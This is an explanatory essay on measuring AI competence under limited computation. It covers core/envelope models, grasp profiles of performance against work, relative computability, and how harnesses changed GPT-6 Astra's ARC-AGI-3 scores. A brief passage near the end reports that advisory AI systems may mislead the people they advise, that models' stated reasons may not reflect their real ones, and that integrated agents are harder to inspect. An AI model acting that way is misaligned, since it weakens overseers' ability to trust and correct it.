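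Some physical process must also carry out the envelope's computations. If an agent's history includes the results of dividing 907 by 2, 3, 4 and so on, then something physical must have done those divisions. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define an operation called the bridge transform, which takes a joint hypothesis about computations and physical states and identifies, roughly, which computations the universe runs.

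This condition excludes an agent whose "computer" is a coin that happened to land on "prime". But a machine in another city could perform the divisions while the coin supplies the agent's percept. The universe would then run the computation, although the result would never reach the agent. Kosoy considers the condition necessary but possibly too weak, because it does not require the computation to cause the percept.

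Kosoy concludes that the envelope's computing power is another characteristic of the agent's intelligence, alongside $g$ as a function of the price of computation, even though the computer is outside the core. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes a similar view of an AI system that would pursue a person's goals better than the person does. Kosoy notes that the system's faster hardware resembles an additional input and output channel, but considers it a better model of "cognitive power" than extra senses or means of acting.

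The envelope's power must be reported separately because it can change $g$. Suppose the price in the last table applies only to the core's steps. A program that sends the prime test to the envelope then has a complexity of about 10 at every price, ignoring the request itself. At a price of 1, $g$ for a perfect score falls from 13.4 to 9.9, because the envelope makes it easier for a random rival to do as well. If the envelope's steps have the same price as the core's, $g$ stays at 13.4. Kosoy has not settled how to measure the envelope's power, so her proposal lists what to report but gives no rule for combining the items into one competence score.

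### What runs the core

The core also needs computation to choose programs, remember their outputs and revise its beliefs. Suppose the envelope does 100 divisions per second and the deadline is one second. If the core spends 0.9 seconds choosing a program, the envelope has time for only ten divisions, and the agent passes on 907 just as the slow machine did. With a faster core, the agent would get the answer from the same envelope.

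A modeller could give the core its own machine, but then some computing power remains inside the agent, and the original question arises again for the core and its machine. Running the core on the envelope doesn't help, because something has to send the request that starts it. The modeller could also not count the core's computation, as Legg and Hutter do for their policies, but then the core could test every number itself before answering and would not need the envelope.

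Kosoy's programme in effect gives the core a limited machine. She wants learning algorithms that are feasible to run, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests polynomial time as one way to make this precise, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, $n$. This is looser than Russell and Subramanian's constant factors. For a problem of size 1,000, it allows both a core that takes $n^2$ steps (a million) and one that takes $n^5$ steps ($10^{15}$).

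How much the core's speed matters depends on the task. In the example with one number a day, the core can request all 999 tests at once and leave the envelope to do up to 29,970 divisions. The core does so little of the work that its speed hardly affects the result. It can even have the envelope run a program that recommends what to run next, and Kosoy expects agents to use what they learn about computation to improve their own learning. But the core still has to make the first request, and under a tight deadline the time that takes can determine the score.

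### Behaviour at two boundaries

Because requests to the envelope are actions, the agent's policy depends on which boundary the modeller uses. Three agents might all answer "prime" in time when given 907. The first has the envelope run trial division, the second has it look the number up in a list, and the third has the list in its core and sends no request. The agents have the same policy to an observer who sees only the numbers and the verdicts, but three different policies to one who also sees the traffic between core and envelope.

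Kosoy therefore describes her measure as far from purely behaviourist, even in the version where the agent is separate from its environment. But recording the requests reveals only the computation that the core sends out. The third agent's lookup leaves no trace at either boundary, though it would become an action if the modeller moved the agent's list to the envelope. It is even less clear where to draw the boundary in a person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's inputs begin at the retina or at the edge of the cortex, and whether an inner monologue counts as input and output. Kosoy speculates that a future version of her measure would treat some of a person's mental life as communication with an internal computer.

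The requests also help predict what happens when the envelope changes. If it slows from 100 divisions per second to 10, the first agent misses the deadline for 907, while the other two still answer correctly. An observer who saw only the verdicts would have no reason to expect this.

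## Performance across a range of work budgets

Kosoy's measure requires choosing how heavily to count computation, and most of the earlier proposals require choosing a particular machine, deadline or penalty. In *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), Sunehag avoids these choices by recording how well a system can perform at every work budget.

Before starting a comparison, the modeller must still decide what is inside the system, which operations count as work, how much outside information the system may receive and how to grade its answers. For a chess engine, the system's state $r$ could include the program and its opening book. The context $x$ is the position on the board. The task input $p$ is any extra help with that position, such as a hint, and unlike a change to the book, it affects only the current run.

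### Least work and grasp

For a given task, the least work is the smallest amount of work with which the system can reach performance level $q$ from state $r$, using a task input of at most $\lambda$ symbols:

$$w_r^{q}(\lambda) = \min\{\text{Work}(r, x, p) : |p| \le \lambda \text{ and the answer reaches level } q\}$$

If no permitted input leads to level $q$, the least work is infinite. The system's grasp at work budget $w$ is the set of levels it can reach within that budget:

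$$\mathcal{G}_r(\lambda, w) = \{q : w_r^{q}(\lambda) \le w\}$$

With $\lambda$ fixed, these sets form the system's grasp profile, which one can usually draw as a curve of best performance against work. A modeller can also fix the budget and ask how much help the system needs. The work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest input that lets the system reach level $q$ within budget $w$:

$$K_r^{q}(w) = \min\{\lambda : w_r^{q}(\lambda) \le w\}$$

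In the prime test, with each division counting as one unit of work, the least work for a correct verdict on 221 is 12 without any help. If the program also accepts a divisor to try first, the four-bit hint "13" reduces the least work to 1. Because 907 is prime, no such hint can help, and its least work stays at 29. But if the program accepted finished verdicts as input, one bit would be enough for either number, and the result would no longer measure the ability to test primes. A comparison therefore has to fix both the form and the length of the input. Least work also assumes that whoever supplies the input picks the best one. If the system has to find its own hint, the search counts as work.

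Sunehag uses these definitions to make knowledge depend on a budget. He counts a system as knowing how to reach a level if the least work it needs for that level is within a chosen threshold. The prime test meets this definition for classifying 221 at a threshold of 12 divisions but not at 10. Chomsky's account of what a speaker knows has no such threshold.

One of Sunehag's examples is a search for an unknown string of $n$ bits. A test program accepts exactly one such string. Given its first $k$ bits, the system tries every string that begins with them, in numerical order, and each test counts as one unit of work. The other $n-k$ bits can take $2^{n-k}$ values. Sunehag makes the correct string all 1s, which comes last, so the system always needs $2^{n-k}$ tests. For $n = 20$:

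| Bits given | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

Each extra stored bit halves the work, the same trade-off between searching and storing as in Kosoy's measure. With a budget of $w$ tests, the work-bounded complexity is $n - \lfloor \log_2 w \rfloor$. For example, a system with a budget of 1,000 tests needs 11 bits, because 9 unknown bits leave 512 strings to test and 10 leave 1,024. These figures describe one search procedure, and a system that found the string by analysing the test program could have a very different profile.

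### Systems that answer at random

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so the work they need varies from run to run. Sunehag defines the reliable work budget of such a system as the smallest budget at which it succeeds with a required probability. He compares two versions of a system, one that produces a correct answer with probability 1/10 per attempt and one that does so with probability 2/5. A controller checks each answer and returns it if it is correct or tries again if it is not. Each attempt, including the check, takes an amount of work $c$.

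If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $\theta$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. To succeed with probability $\alpha$, the controller needs $(1-\theta)^k \le 1-\alpha$, and the smallest such $k$ is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-\theta)} \right\rceil$$

For 90% reliability, the first version needs $\log 0.1 / \log 0.9 \approx 21.9$ attempts, rounded up to 22, and the second needs $\log 0.1 / \log 0.6 \approx 4.5$, rounded up to 5. The reliable work budgets are therefore $22c$ and $5c$. For 99% reliability, they are $44c$ and $10c$.

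The difference disappears if the task input can select the answer. The example has only two possible answers, so one bit can select the correct one, and both versions then produce it with work $c$. Two systems can thus have the same least work even though one needs over four times as much as the other to succeed reliably without help. Training may reduce the work a system needs to succeed reliably without help, even if it adds no answer the system could not already produce.

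Reliable budgets are also hard to combine. Suppose a task has two independent stages, each of which takes 1 unit of work with probability 0.9 and 11 units with probability 0.1. Each stage has a 90% budget of 1 unit, but both finish within 2 units only 81% of the time, so the 90% budget for the whole task is 12 units. A modeller who measures two parts of a system separately, such as Kosoy's core and envelope, therefore cannot add their reliable budgets to get one for the whole system.

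### When the curves cross

One system grasp-dominates another if it can reach at least the same levels at every budget. For systems 0 and 1, system 1 dominates if

$$\mathcal{G}_0(\lambda, w) \subseteq \mathcal{G}_1(\lambda, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

System 1 dominates system 0 if it performs at least as well at every work budget, or equivalently, if it needs no more work to reach any performance level that system 0 can reach. Dominance requires no weights or prices, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

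The programs built from the three procedures of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter are a convenient example. If one second on the original machine counts as one unit of work, they need the following amounts to reach each quality:

| Program | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | never | never |
| $r_2$ | 5 | 5 | never |
| $r_3$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $r_1r_2$ | 2 | 7 | never |
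| $r_1r_3$ | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| $r_2r_3$ | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| $r_1r_2r_3$ | 2 | 7 | 14 |

The program $r_2r_3$ dominates $r_2$, because it reaches 0.2 and 0.5 just as quickly and eventually reaches 0.7 as well. Neither $r_2$ nor $r_1r_2$ dominates the other, as with the two invented chess engines. With a budget of 3, only $r_1r_2$ has an answer, but with a budget of 6, $r_2$ has the better one. No program in the table dominates $r_3$, $r_1r_3$, $r_2r_3$ or $r_1r_2r_3$, so four of the seven programs remain candidates for the best.

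The earlier comparison of these programs needed a separate column for each machine speed, but this table applies to all three speeds because a faster machine does the same work sooner. Multiplying a six-second deadline by the machine's speed gives a work budget of 3 on the half-speed machine, 6 on the original and 12 on the double-speed one. The best qualities within those budgets are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

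Real systems often fail to dominate one another too. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares computer-using AI agents and finds that no model family dominates across its benchmarks. The best choice depends on the benchmark and on the performance required within a time or cost limit. The best way to use a single system can also change with the budget. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), several language-model agents initially gained more from continuing a session than from starting independent ones. At the largest budgets, pooled results favoured independent sessions for every agent.

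*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) proposes a single score, the Anytime Index, to summarise performance over a range of token budgets. In its experiments, the index ranked methods in much the same order as their final scores did, partly because the budgets on one benchmark covered only about 100 to 800 tokens. Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, object to a similar score for optimisation algorithms because it forces a ranking between every pair of algorithms and obscures the trade-offs over time.

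Their objection is strongest when nobody has a reason to weight one budget more than another. A designer who knows the probability of each deadline has a reason to weight budgets differently. Russell and Subramanian value a sequence of procedures by averaging its curve, weighted by those probabilities. This gives a definite ranking for that mail sorter, though a different distribution of deadlines could give another.

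### Work done in the past

A stored answer can improve a system's curve without making its machine any faster. Sunehag measures the improvement by comparing two states that differ only in the stored component. If $r^+$ has the component and $r^-$ does not, the saving is

$$\Delta = w_{r^-}^{q}(\lambda) - w_{r^+}^{q}(\lambda)$$

For the number 907, a list of answers reduces the minimum work from 29 divisions to one lookup, a saving of 28 units. Sunehag credits a saving to earlier work only if earlier counted computation produced the component responsible for it, the component stayed in the system's state, and nobody supplies it again as input.

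Making the list also takes work. Testing every number from 2 to 1,000 by trial division takes 5,288 divisions, or about 5.3 per number. If each question is about a random number from this range and a lookup takes as much work as one division, the list saves an average of 4.3 divisions per question. After about 1,232 questions, it has saved as much work as it took to make, ignoring the work of writing it down.

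A short program can also store the benefit of earlier work. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps only the remainder after division by 2. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. After two steps, the middle of three cells has entered the sum twice and cancels out, and the same cancellation works for every power of two. The value after 1,024 steps is therefore the remainder when the sum of two starting cells, 1,024 places apart, is divided by 2. A program that uses this shortcut only has to scan along the row and add the two cells. Unlike the list of primes, it works for rows of any length, but someone first has to discover the shortcut.

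Sunehag counts the work of obtaining such a program or list as a separate task. The modeller states a requirement, such as a correct verdict on each of the 999 numbers in one step with no hint. The task is to produce any state that meets it. Acquisition depth is the least work this takes, from a stated starting condition, with a limit on the input:

$$d_a(s) = w_a(C + s)$$

Here $a$ is the acquiring system's starting state, $C$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs a suitable state on the reference machine, and $s$ is a small margin. Without the limit, someone could supply the finished list as input, and acquiring it would require little more than copying.

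Trial division shows that the list's acquisition depth is at most 5,288 divisions plus the work of writing it. A better method, such as crossing out the multiples of each prime, might take less work. The work somebody did to build a system therefore gives only an upper bound, and a lower bound requires proof that no permitted method takes less. Sunehag proves a lower bound for a group of $n$ workers with $n$ roles, where each role has exactly one suitable worker. Finding the right assignment by testing one worker in one role at a time can take $n(n-1)/2$ trials. With ten workers, that is 45 trials, although filling a named role takes a single action once the assignment is known.

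The starting condition acts as a boundary in time. Fine-tuning a pre-trained language model can take far less work than training one from scratch, so the same capability can have a much lower acquisition depth from one starting point than from another. For the chess transformer, the modeller would have to decide whether the process begins before or after the conventional engine produced the transformer's training data.

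Unlike least work and grasp, depth also requires a reference machine. Changing that machine can alter $C$ by a few symbols. In the search for an unknown string, a ten-bit difference in the permitted input can change the depth by a factor of 1,024.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes plotting performance against a single measure of resource use that, for large pre-trained models, includes all the energy used in pre-training. This ensures that training is counted, but someone has to decide how to divide it among later tasks. For example, building the list of primes adds about 53 divisions per question if the list is used to answer 100 questions, and about 0.05 if it is used to answer 100,000. Sunehag keeps inputs, acquisition, later work and storage as four separate quantities and combines them only when the modeller supplies weights.

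### What a process can decide with outside help

Sunehag's curve shows how much work each achievement takes. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026), Lu asks what a process could decide if work were unlimited. The paper models agents that can rewrite every part of themselves, including the procedure that proposes the changes.

A decision task $D$ is a set of whole numbers, and the agent must determine whether each number it receives belongs to the set. The agent's own resource $A$ is another set, about which it can ask the same kind of question and always get the right answer. The notation $D \le_T A$ means that some program with access to $A$ decides $D$ correctly and halts on every number. The agent may also consult an outside resource $E$, such as a teacher or a database. The join of the two resources uses even numbers for questions about $A$ and odd numbers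 for questions about $E$:

$$A \oplus E = \{2n : n \in A\} \cup \{2n+1 : n \in E\}$$

Lu's resource-accounting theorem covers processes whose starting state, revisions, evaluations and final answers are all computable from this join by one uniform procedure. If the complete process decides $D$, then

$$D \le_T A \oplus E$$

Lu proves this with a single program that simulates the whole process, including every revision, and sends each question to the correct half of the join. If the agent can already compute $E$ from $A$, consulting $E$ adds nothing to what it can decide.

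Rewriting its own code therefore cannot let an agent decide more than its resources allow, but adding new resources can. An agent that forwards every question to $E$ can decide $E$ without changing its code. The procedure must also be able to determine which resource to consult. In one of Lu's examples, there are infinitely many helpers, and each answers either "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. Each helper is trivial by itself, but it may be impossible to compute from $A$ which ones answer "yes".

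Lu stresses that the accounting depends on the declared boundary. A modeller who includes the teacher in the baseline starts with the enlarged resource, while one who leaves it out records its answers as additional access. The limit on the complete process is $A \oplus E$ in both cases. The boundary affects only whether the agent gets credit for what the teacher supplies. Lu also counts help used to build and train the agent. Removing the teacher afterwards shows that the agent can answer without it, but not that the agent could have learned without it.

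The theorem places no limit on time or memory, so it applies equally to the slow machine and the fast one. Lu's example is an agent that keeps extending a table of answers to a computable task. As the table grows, the agent can answer more questions quickly, but the class of tasks it could decide with unlimited work stays the same. Kosoy's envelope may determine whether the agent meets a deadline, but it also adds nothing to that class if the core can already run any program. The theorem therefore rules out very little for an ordinary digital agent consulting other ordinary programs.

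### What the modeller still has to choose

The modeller can use the grasp profile to measure competence under limited computation without deciding whether the allowance belongs to the agent's processor or the environment's clock, a choice that caused problems for the earlier measures. In the prime test, the slow and fast machines run the same program, so they have the same curve. In one second, the slow machine reaches the point on it for 10 divisions and the fast machine reaches the point for 100. Once the task, inputs and work rule are fixed, the program has a definite competence, given by a curve rather than a single number.

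The modeller still has to decide where the system ends. Take Kosoy's agent that sends 907 to its envelope for trial division. Suppose the core cannot divide and needs one step to pass on a verdict:

| System | Input allowed | Least work for 907 |
|---|---|---|
| Core and envelope | none | 30 |
| Core alone | none | infinite |
| Core alone | one bit, containing the envelope's verdict | 1 |

The physical process can be the same in the first and third rows. With the wider boundary, the agent does 29 divisions and passes on the result, while with the narrower one it receives the answer from outside. Sunehag calls the boundary a fundamental choice and keeps it fixed within each comparison, but gives no rule for drawing it. The same choice arises for a language model and the software around it.

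The rule for counting work also determines how much of the machine belongs to the system. One processor may divide in a single instruction, while another divides by repeated subtraction. Their performance curves differ if each instruction counts as one unit of work, but are the same if each division does. Sunehag's general theory permits rules that count only selected operations, so a run could continue forever with a finite amount of counted work. A sufficiently lenient rule could make almost any system look efficient. Tokens and money are easier to measure, but Sunehag warns that how they relate to counted work depends on the implementation.

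Parallel computing complicates the conversion from speed to work budget, because processors may repeat some of each other's work, as Stockfish's threads did. A curve of performance against total work counts the repeated work but doesn't show any time saved by running in parallel. For a task with a deadline, the modeller also needs a curve of performance against elapsed time, which again depends on the machine.

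Sunehag's paper is very recent, and there do not yet appear to be any published replies to it.

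## A language model, its harness and its token budget

Sunehag leaves it to the modeller to decide where a system ends. An engineer can try different boundaries with a language-model agent because its parts can be changed separately. The model's trained parameters, or weights, only turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token. Other software, called the harness, has to build that text, pass the model's replies on to the world, keep a memory of what happened and decide when to stop. An engineer can run the same weights in another harness, add or remove a tool, or change how many tokens the model generates.

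ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, has become the main test case. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as turn-based and abstract, with no instructions, so players must work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. Each turn, the harness sends the model the current game state and receives a reply. The developer version in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* searches the reply for the name of an available action or for structured text containing exactly one action. If the structured text is invalid, the harness prompts the model again.

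Suppose the model's first reply is invalid and its second is a good move. The game receives only the good move. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on where the evaluator draws its boundary:

| What counts as the agent | Its input | Its own work | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | All the text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Picking the token, memory, tools |
| The model writing a whole reply | The prompt, with any notes from earlier turns | Reasoning and reply | Storing notes, retries, tools |
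| The model and its harness | The state of the game | Also notes, summaries and retries | Any separate computer that runs code |
| The model, harness and tools | The state of the game | Also running the code | Training the model and building the harness |

It is hard to say whether the model's notes belong inside or outside the agent. In one game, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. The model composed this line, but the harness stored it and included it in a later prompt. On the second row of the table, the note therefore counts as outside information, like a hint in Sunehag's framework, while on the third row it counts as the agent's own memory.

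Tools raise the same difficulty. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the game. A separate computer ran these programs, much as Kosoy's envelope does. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, and points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

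None of these boundaries includes the processor. The games wait for each move, so the agent would get the same score on a processor half as fast. The only parts of its computing power that affect the score are the number of tokens and the memory, and the harness controls much of both.

### Remembering between moves

In July 2026, ARC Prize gave an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

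OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. The new harness kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. It also gives no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed to the gain.

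An invented example explains how a better score can take fewer tokens. Suppose a model needs $u$ tokens to work out a game's rules and $m$ tokens to choose each move once it knows them. For $n$ moves, it generates

$$u + nm \text{ tokens if it keeps its reasoning,} \qquad n(u + m) \text{ if it loses it after each move.}$$

With $u = 3{,}000$ and $m = 200$, fifty moves take 13,000 tokens if the model keeps its reasoning and 160,000 if it doesn't. On a budget of 20,000 tokens, it can make 85 moves in the first case and only six in the second. The weights and the budget are the same in both cases. A token budget limits how many tokens the model may use, but the harness helps determine how many of them go to repeating old work.

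The benchmark penalises the waste of rediscovering the rules before every move only if the model also plays worse. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline and does not count thinking between actions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 testers.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this lets providers use different settings, and accepted that as long as they report the settings and the cost.

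### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. Its Standard harness offers every provider's models the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whichever visible notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the provider designed. For Astra, it preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't read and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost at six settings of reasoning effort, on games that are not public:

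| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best Standard run scored 62.7% and the best adapter run 99.9%. Even the worst adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points, and every adapter run cost less than every Standard run. These results are not enough to establish Sunehag's grasp-dominance, which also depends on the scores within each smaller budget, because the table gives only final scores. For example, ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000. All twelve runs cost more than that, so the table doesn't show which harness would have been ahead at that limit.

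The effort setting changes how the model reasons without changing its weights, but it doesn't cap tokens. With the adapter, the cost falls with each increase in effort from "none" to "max", so ranking these runs by effort would not rank them by the amount of computation they used. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. It may occur because a model that thinks longer about each move makes fewer moves, and so reads the history less often.

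As with chess programs and processors, how much of the gain we credit to the harness depends on which change comes first. The score rises by 81.1 points from low effort on the Standard harness to maximum effort on the adapter. The harness accounts for 80.5 of these points if we change it first, but only 35.9 if we raise the effort first. Much of this difference arises because a run that already scores 98% has almost nothing left to gain. ARC Prize also reports single runs instead of averages, so small differences may be noise, perhaps including the odd result that "low" effort scored worse than "none".

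In the row for no reasoning effort, the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so the gain would have to come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the features one at a time.

On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. These figures cover 167 combinations of game and effort setting, across public and non-public games. They exclude games solved only with the adapter, so they may understate the difference.

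ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare providers because every model gets the same interface. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

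The headline goes too far, though, because the 62.7% also came from a harness. A shared interface is fair in that every model faces the same conditions, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because some models may have trained under conditions closer to it than others. OpenAI says it trains its models with their past reasoning retained, so their weights suit a harness that retains it, much as the best mail-sorting program suits one speed of machine. For comparisons with people, the adapter is arguably fairer, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking between moves. ARC Prize used an adapter run for that comparison. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

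ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses under separate labels. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't name the harnesses, and its figure for GPT-6 comes from the adapter, so these scores are not comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Harnesses can also have large effects on other companies' models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

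### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general account of why harnesses matter so much. Its "cut" runs through the agent, between a learned core that produces text and an engineered runtime (here, the harness and its tools) that turns the text into actions. This differs from the Cartesian boundary, which separates the agent from its environment.

Brains have no such division, according to the paper. They evolved to regulate behaviour through feedback, and prediction developed because it improved that regulation. Older circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, and newer circuits adjust them rather than replace them. The parts of the brain that predict are closely connected to those that move muscles and store memories. Engineers developed language models in the opposite order, first training them to predict text and then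 adding tools and control software so that the predictions could produce actions.

In a strongly divided agent, the runtime holds the permissions, the memory format and the rules for retrying and stopping. The core has information about these only if the runtime puts them into text. The stopping rule determines how much computation the agent uses on a task, so the runtime can control how long the core runs, whereas Russell and Subramanian's programs control their own running time.

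Separating the model from its harness has advantages. Human writing records the results of people's planning and correction, so a model trained on it starts with methods that would take a lot of trial and error to discover. The model can also pass calculations to ordinary software, which carries them out reliably. Because the model and harness exchange only text or structured commands, developers can log, restrict or check what passes between them without retraining the model.

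The main drawback is that the core can affect the world only through what it writes in that format. A model's uncertainty affects the runtime only if the model expresses it in words or commands, whereas a person's confidence or alertness affects their decisions continuously. Small changes in the format can also change behaviour a great deal, so a model may perform below its ability in a badly designed runtime until a minor fix produces a sudden gain that nobody had tested for. A model trained on records of other people's actions may also misjudge its own chances of success when it acts, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

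OpenAI's rerun of the July test clearly shows the hidden ability that the paper warns about, since two settings nearly tripled the score. The results are weaker evidence that the narrow channel holds agents back. The Standard harness requires Astra to put anything it needs to remember into visible notes, and the adapter removes that requirement, which fits the paper's account. But a mismatch with training could also explain the poor scores, and a model trained to rely on its notes might do much better with the same harness. The adapter is also an engineered runtime, and it nearly reached the maximum score, so at least in these games a cut of some kind is compatible with excellent play. However, the games are deterministic and wait for each move, and according to the paper, divided agents should have the most difficulty where feedback is fast and disturbances are common.

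The paper describes three designs, which differ in where control lies. Bounded services plan, check or forecast, but people and institutions keep the authority to act. This limits what the system can do directly, but it can still mislead the people it advises, and they may stop checking its advice. Cartesian agents combine a learned core with an engineered runtime and have the advantages and drawbacks described above. Integrated agents learn more of the control themselves, including when to stop and what to remember. They could cope better with disturbances, but developers would have fewer places to inspect or restrict them.

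Real systems are moving towards the integrated design. When developers train a model on the results of its own tool use, it can learn rules for stopping and recovering from errors that used to be in the harness. Companies may also sell the model and its harness as one product, so that users don't see the boundary between them even though it still exists. For example, a harness might stop a model after three failed attempts, and the next version of the model might learn to do this itself. The whole system would behave the same way, but the rule would have moved from the harness into the weights. An evaluator who counts only the weights as the agent would record an improvement, while one who also counts the harness would see no change.

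### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues would expect evaluators to disagree like this. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame, a set of choices that an observer must make first. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each requires its own choice.

An agent must be an individual, which requires a boundary between it and its surroundings. It must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. An observer needs a causal model to test this, and the answer can depend on which variables the model contains. If a game ends because the harness reached its limit on moves, an observer whose causal model has no variable for that limit might attribute the ending to the language model.

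The agent must have a goal. This requirement is too easy to satisfy on its own, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Every system's behaviour is also consistent with a reward that is always zero. An observer therefore needs a rule, such as a preference for simple goals, to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones.

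Finally, the agent must adapt, and the observer has to say which changes count as adaptation. A fixed policy responds to its inputs, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy counts. Whether Astra adapts in a new game also depends on which changes count, because its notes change from turn to turn while its weights stay the same.

Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may be a special case, since choosing it only settles which system we are talking about. Their argument therefore depends on all four conditions. It shows persuasively that each condition requires a choice, but they also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim because a necessary choice can still have better and worse options. They mention one standard for choosing, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when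 doing so is useful. An observer could prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. They leave this to further research.

ARC Prize ran two different processes to get the two Astra scores. In one, the model's reasoning state carried over between moves, and in the other it didn't. The two scores are therefore not evidence for frame-dependence, which is about one process that observers can divide up in different ways, like Jiang's image-shrinking step. In the adapter run that scored 99.9%, one observer can credit the score to a model with a memory and another to a model that received outside help with remembering. They agree on every move and on the score, so no further harness test could prove either of them wrong.

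The scores do support the reply that some boundaries predict better than others. Someone who knows only that the model is Astra, and guesses the overall average of 71.5% for each of the twelve scores in the table, is wrong by 26.8 points on average. Also knowing the effort setting, and guessing the average for that setting, leaves the error at 26.8 points. Knowing the harness instead, and guessing its average (44.7% for Standard and 98.3% for the adapter), reduces the error to 7.5 points. These averages come from the same twelve runs, so the guesses would do somewhat worse on new ones, but the difference is large. Treating the harness as part of the agent therefore gives better predictions of how well Astra will play these games than leaving it out.

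A different question can favour a narrower boundary. An engineer choosing a model for a harness she already has wants to know how the weights differ, so comparing 62.7% with 7.8% on the Standard harness is more useful to her than the 99.9%. Predictive power therefore helps to choose a boundary only after somebody has decided what to predict. Abel and colleagues could fairly call that decision another part of the frame, but it is not arbitrary for the engineer, or for a customer buying the model and harness as one product, because each has a practical reason for it.
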